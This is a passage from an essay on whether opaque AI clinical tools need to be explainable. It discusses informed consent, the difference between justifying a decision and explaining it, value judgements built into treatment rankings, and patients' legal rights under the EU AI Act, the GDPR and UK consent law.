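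Chan's two exceptions are for advice that the doctor can confirm and for patients with little to lose, who would have to give informed consent under conditions like those for experimental treatments. A third seems to follow from what Chan says about a doctor who disagrees with a tool. Chan thinks the doctor could reasonably tell the patient about the disagreement, answer questions, explain that the tool is opaque and let the patient decide. If patients may accept opaque advice that their doctor objects to, it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to accept it when the doctor does not object.

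### A 70% chance of relief, or an explanation

Prince and Savulescu describe a choice of this kind. A woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black-box tool suggests a medication plan that substantially reduced pain for 70% of patients in trials, but the tool can't explain why the medication works. Her doctor disagrees and offers a different treatment, which has a 50% chance of success but comes with an explanation. The doctor asks her which she would like to try.

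Prince and Savulescu think using the tool is justifiable here, because the woman knows that an explanation is missing and can weigh that against the better odds. They don't think the odds alone determine what she should choose. Women with endometriosis, a common cause of pelvic pain, wait an average of 6.6 years for a diagnosis, and many women report that doctors distrust their accounts of pain. After an experience like that, a patient might value an explanation for its own sake.

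A rough calculation shows how much she would have to value it. Let relief from the pain be worth 1 to her, and let the explanation be worth *v* whether or not the treatment works. The explained treatment is the better choice if:

0.5 + *v* > 0.7

So the explanation must be worth more than a fifth as much to her as relief from ten years of pain. Some patients may value an explanation that highly, but most probably don't.

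If the first treatment fails, she may be able to try the other. If success with one doesn't depend on success with the other, 85 of every 100 such patients will eventually get relief, whichever treatment comes first. The order does affect how long they wait, because 30 in 100 will need a second treatment if they start with the tool's suggestion, compared with 50 if they start with the doctor's.

Chan's point about persistence could change these odds. The unexplained medication would lose its lead if only five patients kept taking it for every seven who kept taking the explained one. But if the researchers counted everyone they assigned to the medication, as they should have, the 70% already accounts for people who stopped taking it.

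The case is a weaker reply to Holm and Chan than it first appears, because it lacks only an explanation of how the medication works, which neither of them demands. They want to know why the tool chose this medication for this woman. If the tool suggests the same plan to everyone with her condition, the answer is that the plan helped 70% of them. The tool's reasons matter if it suggests different plans to different women, because the 70% is then an average across those plans and hers may be one of the less successful ones.

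### Diagnoses that nobody can explain

Justin Blackman and Richard Veerapen, in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that patients already agree to treatment based on diagnoses that nobody can fully explain. These include idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and diagnoses of exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out everything else because no test confirms them. Blackman and Veerapen found nobody in the literature who worries about informed consent in these cases, and they suspect a double standard.

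This is a good answer to anyone who thinks consent requires knowledge of causes. It is less effective against Holm, because doctors can still say how they reached such diagnoses. A doctor who diagnoses idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis can't say why the patient's lungs are scarring, but can point to the scars on a scan. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the diseases the tests ruled out, and the patient can ask whether anyone checked for another. When an opaque AI tool makes the diagnosis, the patient may have nothing comparable to ask about.

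Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque tools to clinical guidelines, in reply to the charge that a clinician who relies on unexplained output fails in due diligence. Doctors follow guidelines without checking all the research behind them. However, a guideline specifies which patients it applies to and what treatment they should get, so a doctor can see when a patient is an exception. In that respect a guideline is not a black box, even if few doctors know why the committee chose a particular threshold.

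Their best argument is a dilemma about treatment advice. Clinicians who have other knowledge to base a plan on can use it to explain the plan to the patient. Those who have none couldn't assess the tool's explanation anyway, and would have to rely on how well the tool performed in testing. But many clinicians are somewhere in between. Mary's doctor could not have worked out the best treatment from hundreds of variables, but knows whether her genetic test came back.

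### Justifying a decision without explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think that people who ask for explanations are usually asking for the wrong thing. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, knowing the blood service will test for it. His motive explains why he donates but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

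Post hoc explanations, they argue, are supposed to supply motivating reasons but fail to do so. What matters to people affected by a decision is whether good reasons support it, so those people should have a right to a justification, not an explanation. Similarly, appeal judges assess whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and don't try to discover what the trial judge was really thinking.

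In Babic and colleagues' medical example, Tom is low on a waiting list for a kidney. He couldn't tell from a list of weighted factors whether his place is fair. A justification would refer to how badly each patient needs a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed, and it would rule out considerations such as race. Babic and colleagues want people to supply the justification, because they doubt that software should make moral judgements. Even if Tom's place doesn't change, giving him a justification shows him some respect.

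Tom has a stronger claim to reasons than most patients do. Mary benefits from an opaque tool's accuracy if it picks her treatment well, but Tom gets nothing from that accuracy if the tool gives the kidney he needs to someone else, so good overall results give him little reason to accept the decision. Jon Rueda and colleagues argue in *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) that fair procedures require explainability when AI allocates scarce care. Prince and Savulescu likewise think that a patient who is refused a liver may reasonably want to know why.

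Michael Da Silva disagrees, arguing in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that public justification doesn't require anyone to explain how a tool works, and that administrative bodies can check whether it is safe and accurate enough to use. But Da Silva is mainly defending lower-risk tools, so the argument offers less support for using opaque tools in decisions about kidneys.

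Babic and colleagues probably separate the two kinds of reason too sharply. They imagine a system for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it, but it also shows that people may have to know what produced a decision before they can tell whether it is justified. Someone could give a plausible justification for every patient's place in the queue without noticing that the car had affected it. To find the fault, they would have to read the system's rule, or change the cars listed in patients' records and see whose place changed. Babic and colleagues allow for something like this in their legal comparison, since they accept that an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

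In Mary's case, the distinction makes little practical difference. Removing both breasts would be justified if it were the best option for someone with her disease and her priorities. If the tool's output is the only evidence that it is, her doctor's justification can be no stronger than the tool's test results.

### Values hidden in a ranking

A tool can predict outcomes perfectly and still rank treatments in the wrong order for the patient. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall warned in 2019 that a tool might rank treatments by how long they extend life when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering.

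Suppose that treatment A gives patients an average of 30 more months, 15 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives them 24 months, 3 of them with severe side effects. If a month with severe side effects is worth *w* of a good month, then:

value of A = 15 + 15*w*

value of B = 21 + 3*w*

A tool that counts every month equally (*w* = 1) ranks A above B, 30 to 24. A patient who thinks a bad month is worth a quarter of a good one (*w* = 0.25) should prefer B, 21.75 to 18.75. The ranking reverses at *w* = 0.5.

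The doctor can help this patient without knowing how the model arrived at its estimates, as long as the developers disclose that the tool ranks treatments by months of life and the tool reports the good and bad months separately. The doctor and patient can then reorder the list, or a designer could let them set *w* themselves. If the tool reports only that A is best, a patient who knows its objective will be wary of the ranking but won't be able to tell that B suits her better.

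Disclosing what an algorithm predicts might have prevented an injustice. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Anyone who learned that it predicted costs would have had grounds to object, even without an explanation of any individual score.

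Simple formulas can also hide value judgements. In 2018 the UK introduced a formula for offering livers that estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant, but counts only the first five years. A 25-year-old who might gain forty years gets credit for five at most. People can follow every step of this formula, so an interpretable model does not guarantee that patients will know about or agree with the values built into it.

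Disclosure also has limits. Developers who train a tool to copy doctors' past decisions may be unable to disclose its priorities because they may not know what it has learned to prioritize. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that information about a system's goals and performance helps people protest against the system, but not against an individual decision. Mary might approve of everything the developers disclose and still have no way to discover that the tool misread her genetic test.

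Buijsman proposes that hospitals avoid opaque tools whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, and use ones that support a decision a person can explain without mentioning the tool. A tool that recommends removing both breasts would fail this test. The ECG alert would often pass, because it prompts a physician to examine the patient, and the physician can then explain any treatment by citing the findings. If the physician finds nothing but keeps the patient under observation anyway, the alert is the only reason. That seems acceptable, since observation burdens a patient much less than surgery does.

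### What patients can demand in law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right covers only systems on a list in the Act. In medicine, these include tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare and tools for triaging emergency patients. Most software for diagnosis or treatment is not on the list, because it counts as high-risk under the rules for medical devices instead. So a patient whom a triage tool ranked low might have a claim under Article 86, but Mary probably would not. Even the triage patient might learn only that a nurse had considered the tool's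 score along with other factors.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Da Silva complains that such wording leaves the required standard unclear. The EU's Court of Justice made it clearer in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to what Chan wants doctors to be able to say.

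This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so the right might apply when a hospital allocates beds according to a score. It probably doesn't apply when a doctor weighs a tool's advice and then decides with the patient. Patients therefore have the strongest right to an explanation when clinicians contribute least to the decision, and it may be hard to prove that a doctor who approved a tool's advice never really considered it.

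For most patients, consent law is more useful. In the UK, the Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Under that rule, Mary could insist on hearing about hormone treatment and the risks of surgery. It is less certain that she could insist on knowing that an opaque tool had chosen the surgery, or why. In any case, she could legally refuse the operation without giving a reason.
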